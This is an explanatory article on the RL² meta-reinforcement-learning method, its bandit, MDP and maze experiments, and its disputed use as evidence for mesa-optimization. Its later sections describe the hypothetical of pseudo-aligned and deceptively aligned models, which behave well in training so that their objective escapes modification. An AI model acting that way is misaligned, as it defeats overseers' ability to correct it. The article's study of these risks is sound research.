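# RL² (2016): reinforcement learning inside a trained network, and its use as evidence for mesa-optimization

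## The 2016 idea: train a network whose memory does the learning

RL² uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that can then learn a new task within a few tries, with no further change to its parameters. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, presented it as a remedy for slow learning and did not discuss AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, judged research of this sort the closest machine learning had come to producing a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that runs its own optimization process. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, cite RL² for this reason.

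### Reinforcement learning and its cost

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment in discrete time steps. At each step it receives the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or often into probabilities of actions, and learning means changing that rule to get more reward. *Meta Learning for Control* (Duan, 2017), a doctoral thesis that includes a reworked version of the RL² paper, gives the example of a robot that has to move forward. Its state is the positions and velocities of its parts, its actions are the torques at its joints, and its reward is the distance it moves forward.

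The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything in the past that is relevant to what comes next. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end. The usual aim is to maximize the expected discounted return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

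In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. How it responds to a given input depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that training adjusts little by little. The simplest networks retain nothing from one input to the next. A recurrent network also computes a list of numbers called the hidden state at every step, and receives it back at the next step along with the new input. Experience can therefore change both the weights and the hidden state. The weights change only during training, and they keep their values afterward. The hidden state changes at every step, even after training is finished, and is lost when it is reset.

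Duan and colleagues started from the drawbacks of storing everything an agent learns in the network's weights. The best-known agents of the time, which Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, but they needed tens of thousands of episodes for each game. That is nearly 40 days of nonstop play, compared with two hours for the human player in the same study. A network trained on one game also could not play another well, even though every game used the same architecture and training procedure, as *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, points out.

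The claim about the human player is the weaker part of this comparison. Duan's thesis dropped the statement that the player had mastered a game in two hours and said only that the player could do well after a few trials. The 40-day figure is also dated. In 2020, Kaiser and colleagues proposed a benchmark that allows an agent about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes it as commonly used.

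Duan and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the lack of a good prior. A person starts a new game already knowing a lot about the world, while the agent has to learn all of this from scratch. Bayesian statistics gives an exact way to combine prior knowledge with new evidence, but the calculation is intractable in all but the simplest tasks. Researchers had therefore been designing fast learning algorithms by hand, using approximations suited to particular domains. RL² instead proposed representing the fast algorithm as a recurrent network and using an ordinary slow algorithm to find the weights. The prior then comes from the choice of training tasks.

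### A trial, step by step

The researchers first choose a family of MDPs and a probability distribution over it. They need only a program that can sample tasks from the distribution, not a formula for it. Their simplest family was the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses among k arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. For each new bandit, the program drew every arm's probability uniformly between 0 and 1.

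The program draws a task and lets the agent play n episodes on it, a series that Duan and colleagues call a trial. Each episode begins from a starting state, but the task stays the same throughout the trial. The program then draws another task for the next trial. In a bandit, an episode is a single pull, so a trial is n pulls. In the maze experiments, a training trial was two attempts to find the same target in the same maze.

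At each step the network receives the current state, the action it has just taken, the reward that followed, and a termination flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. (On the first step, placeholder values replace the missing action and reward.) An ordinary policy receives only the state. The other inputs are the information a learning algorithm uses, and ordinary training gives them only to the program that adjusts the weights, while RL² also gives them to the network.

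The network keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next within a trial and loses it between trials. The first episode can therefore influence the second, but only the weights carry information from one task to the next. Duan and colleagues tried versions that reset part of the hidden state after every episode and found no improvement.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed much the same scheme in the same month, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They call a whole trial an "episode", which makes the two papers easy to misread when comparing them. They tested the trained agent with the learning rate set to zero, so its weights stayed fixed while its activations kept changing. If such an agent does better on its fiftieth pull than on its first, the improvement cannot have come from changes to the weights.

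### What the outer loop rewards

Two processes thus run on different time scales. The outer loop is the reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights across many trials. The inner loop is whatever adaptation the network carries out in its activations during one trial. People wrote only the outer loop. The inner loop also has no component of its own. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that one can separate the two stages in theory, but a single recurrent network represents the whole policy.

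The outer loop maximizes the expected discounted reward over the whole trial. This is the same sum as before, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], except that t now runs through all n episodes and the expectation also averages over the distribution of tasks. Maximizing it favors exploration, memory and learning, although the formula has no terms for them, because different tasks can call for different actions. When they do, a policy that acts the same way in every task earns less than one whose hidden state tracks which task it is facing.

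The network and the outer loop both used standard methods. The network was built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose learned gates control how much of the hidden state is overwritten at each step. This makes them easier to train over long sequences. A final layer turned the GRU output into a probability for each action. The outer loop used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which collects a batch of play under the current weights, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. TRPO limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. A second GRU network predicted future reward, and this prediction served as a baseline to make the estimates less noisy.

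For the bandits, the network had 256 GRU units and trained for up to 1,000 iterations with a batch size of 250,000. The paper does not give the unit of the batch size, but if it is time steps, a full run comes to 250 million pulls. Trials were 10, 100 or 500 pulls long, so the "slow" learning in the paper's subtitle (*Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*) would take up to 500,000 times as many pulls as the "fast" learning, even for the longest trials. RL² moves this experience to a stage before the agent meets the task it is meant to learn, without reducing the total, and this helps only if the new task resembles the ones in training.

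### Two arms, two pulls

The smallest interesting case can be worked out by hand. It has two arms, each with a success rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a trial of two pulls, with no discounting.

A policy that ignores the first result earns 1/2 on average from each pull, whichever arms it chooses, and so 1.0 per trial.

Now let the policy use the first result. Before the first pull every success rate p is equally likely. A win makes high rates more credible in proportion to p, which turns the flat distribution into the density 2p, with mean 2/3. After a loss the density is 2(1 − p), with mean 1/3. The untouched arm still has a mean of 1/2. So after a win the agent should stay (2/3 against 1/2), and after a loss it should switch (1/2 against 1/3). Wins and losses are equally likely on the first pull, and the expected total is

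1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 13/12, or about 1.083.

No policy can do better without being told the rates. A player who knew both of them would average 4/3.

The outer loop can find this rule without any instruction to adapt. At the start, the weights are random and the actions are more or less random too. In some trials the network happens to repeat an arm that just gave a reward, and those trials earn more on average than trials in which it leaves such an arm. TRPO therefore raises the probability of repeating an arm when the inputs show that arm and a reward of 1. In the same way, it raises the probability of switching after a reward of 0.

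In this example, exploring on the first pull sacrifices no expected reward, since the two arms look identical beforehand. A small change shows why it matters that the objective covers the whole trial and not a single episode. Suppose that in every task arm A wins with probability 0.55 and only arm B's probability varies, again uniformly. An agent that maximizes the expected reward of each pull separately chooses A both times, for an expected total of 1.10. Trying B first lowers the expected reward of the first pull by 0.05, but the agent can then stay with B at 2/3 after a win or switch to A at 0.55 after a loss. The expected total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 0.275, or about 1.108, so the objective of RL² slightly favours trying B first.

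The best policy for the two identical arms is to pull the same arm again if it just gave a reward and to switch arms if it didn't. A network that follows this rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it earns the highest expected reward that the distribution of tasks and the evidence allow. It does this without comparing options or searching, and it doesn't even need its hidden state, because it receives the last action and the last reward as inputs. Duan observed something like this in larger bandits. A network whose hidden state the researchers reset after every pull still did much better than random choice, apparently by repeating an arm that had just given a reward, though it fell well behind RL² as the trials grew longer.

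Longer trials require memory. With uniform priors, the only relevant facts about an arm are its number of wins s and losses f so far, and its expected win rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Five arms therefore require ten running counts, and a network that plays well over hundreds of pulls has to remember these counts or equivalent information. It could then choose an arm by calculating the value of different courses of action, or by applying a fixed rule of thumb that training has tuned to this family of bandits. Both methods might earn nearly the same reward.

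### Older versions of the idea

In 1990, Cotter and Conwell described recurrent networks that learn with fixed weights. The weights encode a learning algorithm, while the signals circulating in the network's recurrent loops store what it has learned about the current problem. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), which Duan and colleagues name among their inspirations, built on this work by finding the weights through gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. The network saw a long run of examples from one mathematical function, then a run from another, and at each step it also received the correct answer to the previous example. After training, it could learn a new function from a family of quadratics in about 30 examples.

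Younger and colleagues also examined the inner workings of a network that had learned to learn the sixteen possible true-or-false functions of two inputs. They found that its memory cells held a four-part binary code, with one pattern for each function. For this small family, learning a function meant identifying which of the sixteen known functions it was. The network for quadratics was harder to interpret. It produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. Younger and colleagues believed this gave early errors more influence, much as an engineer might lower a learning rate over time.

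A companion paper by the same three researchers, with Hochreiter as first author, has become the usual reference for this approach. The RL² paper cites it, but places it in a line of work where a meta-learner explicitly updates a model's parameters. Wang and colleagues instead say that the learning within each task happens entirely in the dynamics of the recurrent network. On that account, it is a direct ancestor of RL², though the feedback differs. Hochreiter's networks received the right answer at every step, whereas a bandit player sees only the reward from the arm it chose, so it has to decide which arms to learn about as well as how to use what it learns.

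For that second problem, Duan and colleagues draw on the control theorist Feldbaum, who in 1960 studied how to steer a system whose properties are not known in advance. He called this dual control, because the controller has to manage both the system and its own estimate of the system. Formally, the unknown properties are part of the state, but the controller can't observe them. In a bandit problem these are the success rates, and treating them as hidden state turns the whole family of bandits into one larger task, a partially observable MDP. Feldbaum pointed out that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, solves such problems in principle but is usually impractical. Duan and colleagues found this too when an exact solver handled trials of 10 pulls but ran out of memory at 100.

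In these terms, the outer loop of RL² trains a policy with memory on a single, partly hidden task, and one can describe the result completely without calling any part of it a learning algorithm. Conversely, Duan noted that several existing memory tasks, such as finding the platform in a simulated water maze, fit the RL² scheme as instances of meta-learning. Other groups had already trained recurrent networks on these tasks but had treated each one in isolation.

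## What the 2016 experiments showed

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits, small random MDPs and first-person mazes. Good hand-designed algorithms already existed for bandits and small MDPs, so those experiments compared the trained network with strong baselines. The maze experiments tested whether the method still works when the input is an image.

### Bandits

The bandits had 5, 10 or 50 arms and the trials lasted 10, 100 or 500 pulls. In each of these nine settings, Duan and colleagues averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits. The main rivals were:

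- The Gittins index gives each arm a number that combines its expected payoff with the value of learning more about it, and pulls the arm with the highest number.
- UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, which is larger for arms with fewer pulls, and pulls the arm with the highest sum.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible win rate for each arm, given the evidence so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

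The comparison was fair to these algorithms because Duan and colleagues gave the Gittins index and Thompson sampling the true distribution of win rates and tuned the size of UCB1's bonus separately for each setting.

| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Gittins | UCB1 | Thompson | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
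| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 64.5 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 437.8 | 437.1 | 429.5 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 438.9 |

RL² led or tied in five of the six settings with 10 or 100 pulls, but trailed the Gittins index in all three settings with 500 pulls.

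A strategy can beat the Gittins index because the index is optimal only for an endless series of pulls with discounted rewards. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a case with a fixed number of pulls where the index picks a different arm from the Bayes-optimal strategy. When few pulls remain, new information has little time to be useful, so an agent should settle on an arm sooner. The outer loop trained each network for a particular trial length, so it could fit the network's strategy to that length.

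The 10-pull results are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any sensible rule does well over ten pulls. Always pulling the arm with the best record so far earned 6.5 or 6.6, and a network whose hidden state the researchers reset after every pull earned 6.4 to 6.6. Duan later computed that the exact optimum was 6.7 for all three numbers of arms, so the 6.8 in the table must be partly luck. The longer trials are better evidence that the network accumulates information and uses it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9, compared with 402.8 for the best-record rule and 384.1 for the reset network.

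Duan also counted how often each method's most-pulled arm was the best one, in bandits with 5 arms and 500 pulls. When the best arm's win rate was 0.05 to 0.1 above the runner-up's, RL² pulled the best arm most often in 67% of bandits, the Gittins index in 71% and Thompson sampling in 92%. UCB1 with a larger bonus reached 95%, but its total reward averaged 369 across all bandits, compared with 402 for RL². Finding the best arm uses up pulls, and the outer loop rewarded RL² only for its total.

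### Why the hardest bandits pointed to the outer loop

In the hardest setting, with fifty arms, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7, so RL² achieved 88% of the index's advantage over random choice. Fifty arms require a hundred running counts, and the network's 256 GRU units may have been unable to maintain them accurately enough to match the index. Alternatively, suitable weights may have existed, but TRPO failed to find them.

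To decide between these explanations, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index. They recorded the index's choices on many bandits and used supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct answer for every pull. On new bandits, the trained network matched the index's reward. So the architecture can represent a policy as good as the index, and the weakness was in the outer loop. Training with TRPO is harder than imitation because it requires inferring from the rewards which of 500 choices helped.

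*A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) tested the opposite change. It kept TRPO but replaced the recurrent network with one that uses attention to access earlier steps directly, instead of through a hidden state. The score in the hardest setting rose only from 438.9 to 442.6, which fits the diagnosis. In longer trials of 1,000 pulls, however, the attention network scored 889.8 and a recurrent one 847.4, so the new architecture closed nearly half of the gap to the Gittins index, which scored 944.1.

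### Random MDPs

In the second experiment, an action affected which state came next as well as the next reward, whereas in a bandit it affects only the reward. Each task had 10 states and 5 actions, and every episode began in the same state and lasted 10 steps. For each new task, the program drew the average reward of each state-action pair from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and drew the transition probabilities at random. The agent then had between 10 and 100 episodes on that task.

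Most of the competing methods explicitly estimate the MDP and plan with that estimate. BEB adds a bonus for state-action pairs the agent has rarely tried. OPSRL samples several MDPs that fit the evidence and plans optimistically with them. The table shows the best hand-designed method at each length and a control from Duan's thesis that erased the network's hidden state after every episode.

| Episodes | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | RL² | RL² with memory reset |
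|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 | 123.1 |
| 25 | 250.2 | 427.8 (BEB) | 445.7 | 316.4 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 | 646.9 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1,449.2 (OPSRL) | 1,428.8 | 975.6 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1,973.9 (OPSRL) | 1,913.7 | 1,306.2 |

As with the bandits, RL² did best when experience was scarce but fell behind as it increased, though by only 3% at 100 episodes. Duan and colleagues suggest that ten episodes are too few to estimate the whole MDP, so exploiting early works better, and that RL² learned to do this. They again attribute the weaker results on longer trials to the outer loop, whose task becomes harder as trials get longer.

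They did not repeat the imitation test here, and the later attention network casts some doubt on this explanation. Trained with the same outer-loop algorithm, that network reached 94.1% of the reward available to a planner that knows the MDP in advance, compared with 92.2% for RL² and 95.1% for OPSRL. Changing the architecture removed about two thirds of the gap between RL² and OPSRL, so the recurrent network was probably part of the problem.

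The control is the clearest result in this experiment. Without memory from earlier episodes, the network earned a third less at 100 episodes.

### Mazes

The third experiment used ViZDoom, a research platform built on the video game *Doom*. The agent saw a 30×40-pixel color image and could turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or move 10 centimeters forward. It received a reward of 1 for reaching a target, and lost 0.04 at every step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. Training used 1,000 random combinations of maze and target on a 5×5 grid, with two episodes in each. The test used 1,000 new combinations and also larger, 9×9 mazes. Each test trial ran for up to five episodes.

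| Episode | Steps to target, 5×5 | Steps to target, 9×9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

These average path lengths cover only the episodes in which the agent reached the target, over 99% of episodes in the small mazes and about 96% in the large ones. In the small mazes, the average fell by a quarter between the first and second episodes. In episodes three to five, which training had never included, the agent retained most of this gain but did not improve further.

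The agent already had most of its skill in the first episode. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* repeated the maze experiment and found that an agent acting at random needs about 188 steps in a small maze. RL² needed 52 steps in the first episode, which it began knowing nothing about that particular maze, and 39 once it had found the target. On these figures, the general skill stored in the weights saved about 136 steps, roughly ten times the 13 saved by learning within the trial.

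Duan and colleagues also report that the second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of small mazes. This is weaker evidence of memory than the fall in average path length. In Duan's thesis, a network trained on single episodes reached 82.9% on the same measure, although its average path did not shorten (49.4 steps for the first path, 51.1 for the second).

Even in small mazes, the agent occasionally forgot where the target was and kept exploring in the second episode. Results also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random initial weights. The published figures come from the best run, so a typical run would do worse.

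### Simulated robots

Duan's thesis added a comparison with MAML, a method that trains a network's starting weights so that a few steps of ordinary gradient descent adapt it to a new task. The tasks included making a simulated cheetah or four-legged robot run in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed. RL² adapted within one attempt, while MAML could need 40 or more. Duan did not consider this a great success for RL², because the network can identify the task from the reward after a single step and then only has to carry out a behavior it already has.

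Other groups got worse results. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, RL² improved a little early in training on several sets of simulated robot tasks and then hardly at all. Implementation may explain part of this. *RL³* (2023), which proposes an extension of the method, cites evidence that properly implemented recurrent networks are competitive with newer methods. The survey also notes that RL² performs better with PPO, a successor to TRPO, in the outer loop.

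### The parallel experiments at DeepMind

Duan and colleagues mostly drew their tasks from broad, unstructured distributions, while Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a pattern that a learner could exploit. They first trained a network of 48 recurrent units on 20,000 ordinary two-armed bandits, with 100 pulls each. With its weights fixed, the network still learned to choose the better arm on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling or UCB1, but more than the Gittins index. When the researchers removed the reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance. These results too show the method at its best, because they are averages over the best 5 of 100 training configurations.

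The next experiment linked the two arms, so that one arm's win rate was always 1 minus the other's. Networks trained on linked arms did better on them than a network trained on independent arms, because each pull gave them information about both arms. They did worse than that network on independent arms, because training had built the link into their inner loop, which could not adjust when the link was absent.

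Another task tested whether a network would give up reward for information. There were eleven arms, and each trial allowed five pulls. One arm paid 5 and nine paid 1. The remaining arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm paid 5. Trying the other ten arms one by one until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 per trial on average. Pulling the informative arm first earns an average of 0.55, then 5 on each of the other four pulls, for a total of 20.55. The trained network pulled the informative arm first, while Thompson sampling searched through the other arms.

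**Volatile bandits.** In another experiment, the win rates changed during the trial, rarely in some trials and often in others. A good learner should give recent results more weight when the rates change often. To measure this, Wang and colleagues fitted the network's choices to a simple rule in which the estimate of an arm's value moves a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way toward each new reward. The best-fitting α was higher in volatile trials than in calm ones. The same analysis of an agent with a fixed α correctly found no such difference. The fit improved when the analysis allowed for occasional choices the rule could not explain, so the rule was only an approximation and the network was probably computing something else.

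Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) used this kind of network as a model of the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. In their theory, dopamine acts as the outer loop and slowly changes connections in the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then becomes a faster learning system. They gave their network a volatile bandit task from an earlier study of people. With its weights again fixed, the network's learning rate rose and fell much as the human participants' had. They note that these rates were orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 used in training. The rates are hard to compare, since the training rate scales changes to weights and the rates in the task scale changes to an estimated payoff, so the fixed weights are stronger evidence that a separate process was at work.

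Psychologists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free learners, which repeat actions that led to reward, from model-based learners, which use knowledge of what each action leads to. In the 2016 version, action 1 leads to state A with probability 0.75 and otherwise to state B, and action 2 does the reverse. One state usually gives a reward and the other usually doesn't, and the agent has to find out which.

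Suppose the agent takes action 1, lands in B by an unlikely transition, and receives a reward. A model-free learner tends to repeat action 1, whereas a model-based learner switches to action 2, which is more likely to lead back to B. The trained network switched to action 2, although the outer loop that trained it was model-free. Wang and colleagues presented this as behavior that researchers usually interpret as model-based.

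They also gave a reason to doubt that reading. The network could track which state currently gives reward and have a fixed response for each case: action 1 for A and action 2 for B. It would not need to look ahead when choosing, and they suspected that their network worked this way. The 2018 paper ruled out a different model-free explanation but not this one.

The paper therefore added a harder test, with 32 states and a new arrangement of rewards in every trial. The network saw the rewards at the start and had five steps of computation before it could move. It performed almost optimally on arrangements it had not seen in training, and beat an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward. There were over a billion possible arrangements, so the network could not have stored a response for each. This is better evidence of planning than the two-step task, but the network was shown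 the rewards and did not have to discover them by trial and error.

### Behavior and mechanism

The 2018 paper also analyzed activity inside the network. In the volatile bandit task, about 37% of the recurrent units tracked how volatile the rewards were, and suppressing the two units that tracked it most strongly lowered the network's learning rate. The RL² paper contains no such analysis. Duan and colleagues describe the activations as the state of a "fast" reinforcement learning algorithm, but they measured only rewards, success rates and path lengths, which do not show how the network chose its actions.

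## From 2019: cited as the nearest thing to a mesa-optimizer, and disputed

The later dispute is about how the trained networks produced the behavior that the 2016 papers measured. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as actions or plans, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for ones that improve a score. So does a program that compares possible plans. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't qualify, because only its designer searched for a shape that worked.

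Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and good results alone don't show that it is one. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this is hard to check in a neural network. Researchers have limited means of working out from the weights what algorithm a network runs, and nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes mesa-optimization from meta-optimization. In meta-optimization, the assigned task is itself optimization, such as tuning the gradient descent that trains another system. In mesa-optimization, the task can be anything, and the base optimizer finds a model that runs its own search because searching helps it do the task well.

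### How the 2019 paper cites RL²

Hubinger and colleagues cite RL² in two places, with different wording. The first is a footnote in the introduction about what a neural network that optimizes might look like. Its main examples are TreeQN and Universal Planning Networks, two systems whose designers built the planning in. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training alone could produce similar machinery, citing RL² and a paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues, which they take to show that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

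In the related work section, Hubinger and colleagues write more carefully that Duan and colleagues "claim" their trained network is itself doing reinforcement learning, and that Wang and colleagues "claim" theirs implements its own optimization procedure. Hubinger and colleagues endorse neither claim, but write that this kind of research seems "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any in machine learning at the time. Elsewhere they say they expect mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

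The cautious wording fits the evidence better. A network can learn which arm of a bandit gives the most reward by keeping counts and applying a fixed rule to them. Under the 2019 definition, this is learning without optimization. The footnote treats a learned learning algorithm as a learned optimization algorithm, which is the point in dispute.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that memory favors mesa-optimization because it lets a network build on its earlier computations. They call a network that stores information across episodes "completely hypothetical", which seems to overlook how RL² works. RL² stored information across the episodes within every trial, so their description holds only if "episode" means a whole trial, as it does for Wang and colleagues.

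### Why varied tasks might favor an inner optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues give a small model of when training should produce an optimizer. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. The base optimizer has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend f(x) of them on building a model that does x bits of optimization for itself in whatever situation it meets. It divides the rest among the N situations, so each situation gets

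(P − f(x))/N + x.

Increasing x slightly helps in all N situations, so it is worthwhile as long as the extra optimization it requires, f′(x), is less than N. The model should do more of the optimization itself when the situations are more varied.

The model's assumption that every situation needs its own policy doesn't fit bandits well. N looks enormous because RL² trains on a practically endless supply of tasks, but a player who knew the win rates of a five-armed bandit would only ever need one of five policies: always pull arm one, always pull arm two, and so on. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a search there. The two-pull bandit is even simpler, since the best policy is to repeat after a win and switch after a loss.

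### The worry about a second objective

The safety problem is that a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Training selects a model for its results, and several objectives can lead to the same results on the training tasks. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If it learned to seek red things and later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned, and the task of making the two objectives agree the inner alignment problem.

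Neither 2016 paper shows a network pursuing a goal other than reward. In the RL² mazes, the reward always came from reaching the target, so the results cannot distinguish an agent that pursues reward from one that pursues the sight of the target. Networks that Wang and colleagues trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms, but the simplest explanation is that they acted as if the arms were still linked, not that they had a different goal.

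Hubinger and colleagues' most serious scenario is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that the base optimizer won't change its objective. To do this, the model must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, know something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. RL²'s bandit and maze tasks rewarded none of these. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

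### The argument of August 2020

In August 2020, Adam Scholl wrote on a forum for alignment research that DeepMind's results looked like a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. Scholl drew on the 2018 paper about the prefrontal cortex and on an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. Scholl was alarmed that mesa-optimization seemed to require only a system with memory, reinforcement learning to set its weights, and a series of related tasks. By this account, a network that learned had emerged without the researchers trying to make one. Scholl took this as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimizers.

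Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, replied that the result followed from basic theory. When an agent can't see everything relevant to its task, its best policy has to depend on what it has observed so far. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so one should expect it to find one of this kind. Shah compared the bandit player to an agent that plays Pong and looks at the ball before moving. Researchers call the bandit player's use of its observations learning because they have long studied "learning algorithms" for bandits.

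Shah then distinguished two meanings of mesa-optimization. If it means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the results were almost no evidence for it. If it means that a policy can learn without further changes to its weights, any intelligent agent trained this way must do it, so the results should not change anyone's expectations.

Shah's premise about history is sound. Duan and colleagues had described RL² as solving one large, partly observed task. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021), Alver and Precup reported experiments suggesting that the activity of such networks serves as a belief about which task they face. The premise that training finds good policies is less secure, and Shah acknowledged that it had many caveats. On bandit problems with 50 arms and 500 pulls, TRPO failed to find a policy that the same network could learn by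 imitation. How well RL² worked was therefore informative about training, but whether the network searches is a separate question.

The two-pull bandit supports Shah's view on that question. A network that calculates both arms' expected win rates makes the same choices as one that has only the rule about repeating and switching, so no record of their play could be evidence for one explanation over the other.

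Behavior can still be evidence of search when a set of ready-made responses would be too large to store. Hubinger and colleagues argued that an ordinary network that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally, given realistic limits on computation. DeepMind's 2018 test, unlike small bandit problems, provides some evidence of this kind because it had over a billion possible arrangements of rewards.

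Hubinger joined the discussion and agreed with Shah. Hubinger wrote that the results were not new and were not evidence about the internal structure of models, so they were not really evidence about mesa-optimization. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper. The paper's phrase about the "closest" research is compatible with Hubinger's comment, since the research that comes closest to producing something may still not have produced it. The footnote's claim that RL² demonstrates learned optimization is harder to reconcile with the comment.

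### Scholl's reply and the maze

Scholl answered Shah by citing the RL² paper, in which Duan and colleagues had written that the trained agent "also acts as the learning algorithm". Scholl thought they were inferring the algorithm's structure from its behavior, as the DeepMind group had. Shah did not object to the description. They disagreed about whether it should make anyone expect mesa-optimization more strongly, and Shah pointed out that the RL² paper presents its results as a method that works and does not call them surprising.

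Scholl mistakenly attributed part of the evidence to the RL² paper. The passage that calls the network's procedure a "full-fledged reinforcement learning algorithm" and the experiment meant to detect planning both come from Wang and colleagues. They warned that the results of this experiment, the two-step task, had other interpretations. The RL² paper contains no test designed to detect planning.

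Scholl's more concrete argument came from the maze experiment in the RL² paper. Scholl found it hard to imagine how an agent could navigate new mazes quickly and reliably without doing something one could reasonably call searching. But the agent searches for the target by moving around the maze, whereas an optimizer in the 2019 sense searches among possible actions or plans before it acts. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall can explore a maze without comparing any routes. On the second visit, remembering the turns that led to the target would be enough to shorten the path. The maze results fit either a planner or a network with good exploration habits and an imperfect memory.

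Scholl admitted to using "search" very broadly and joked about being a "search panpsychist". Shah replied that in this broad sense any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could make that more or less likely.

Scholl also argued that scaling up networks like those from 2016 might produce search, if the prefrontal cortex really is a larger system of the same kind and people use it to search for plans. This argument doesn't depend on what the 2016 networks computed. It relies on a theory of the brain and on the assumption that size is the main difference between the cortex and such networks.

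### Rules of thumb or compressed inference

Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, suggested a simple rule that might explain the DeepMind results. The network could, 90% of the time, choose whichever option had recently given the most reward, and otherwise choose at random. Such a policy would not consider possible actions and evaluate them.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats markets, evolution and learning as nested optimization processes, replied that this underestimated the networks, since repeating whatever just won is not the best policy in general and one unit would be enough to track the winning arm. On Gwern's account, the networks learn a compressed form of Bayesian inference. Their activations hold the few quantities the decision depends on, such as counts of wins and losses for each arm, and a fairly simple rule turns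 these into an action. Gwern quoted Duff, who in 2002 compared training to compiling a learning strategy in advance and then loading it into the agent.

In the two-pull bandit, Gwern's account and the simple rule predict the same choices. Their predictions differ in longer trials, where a network that lost its memory after every pull performed much worse than RL². That result is evidence against the simplest rules of thumb, but it doesn't show that RL² performs exact Bayesian inference.

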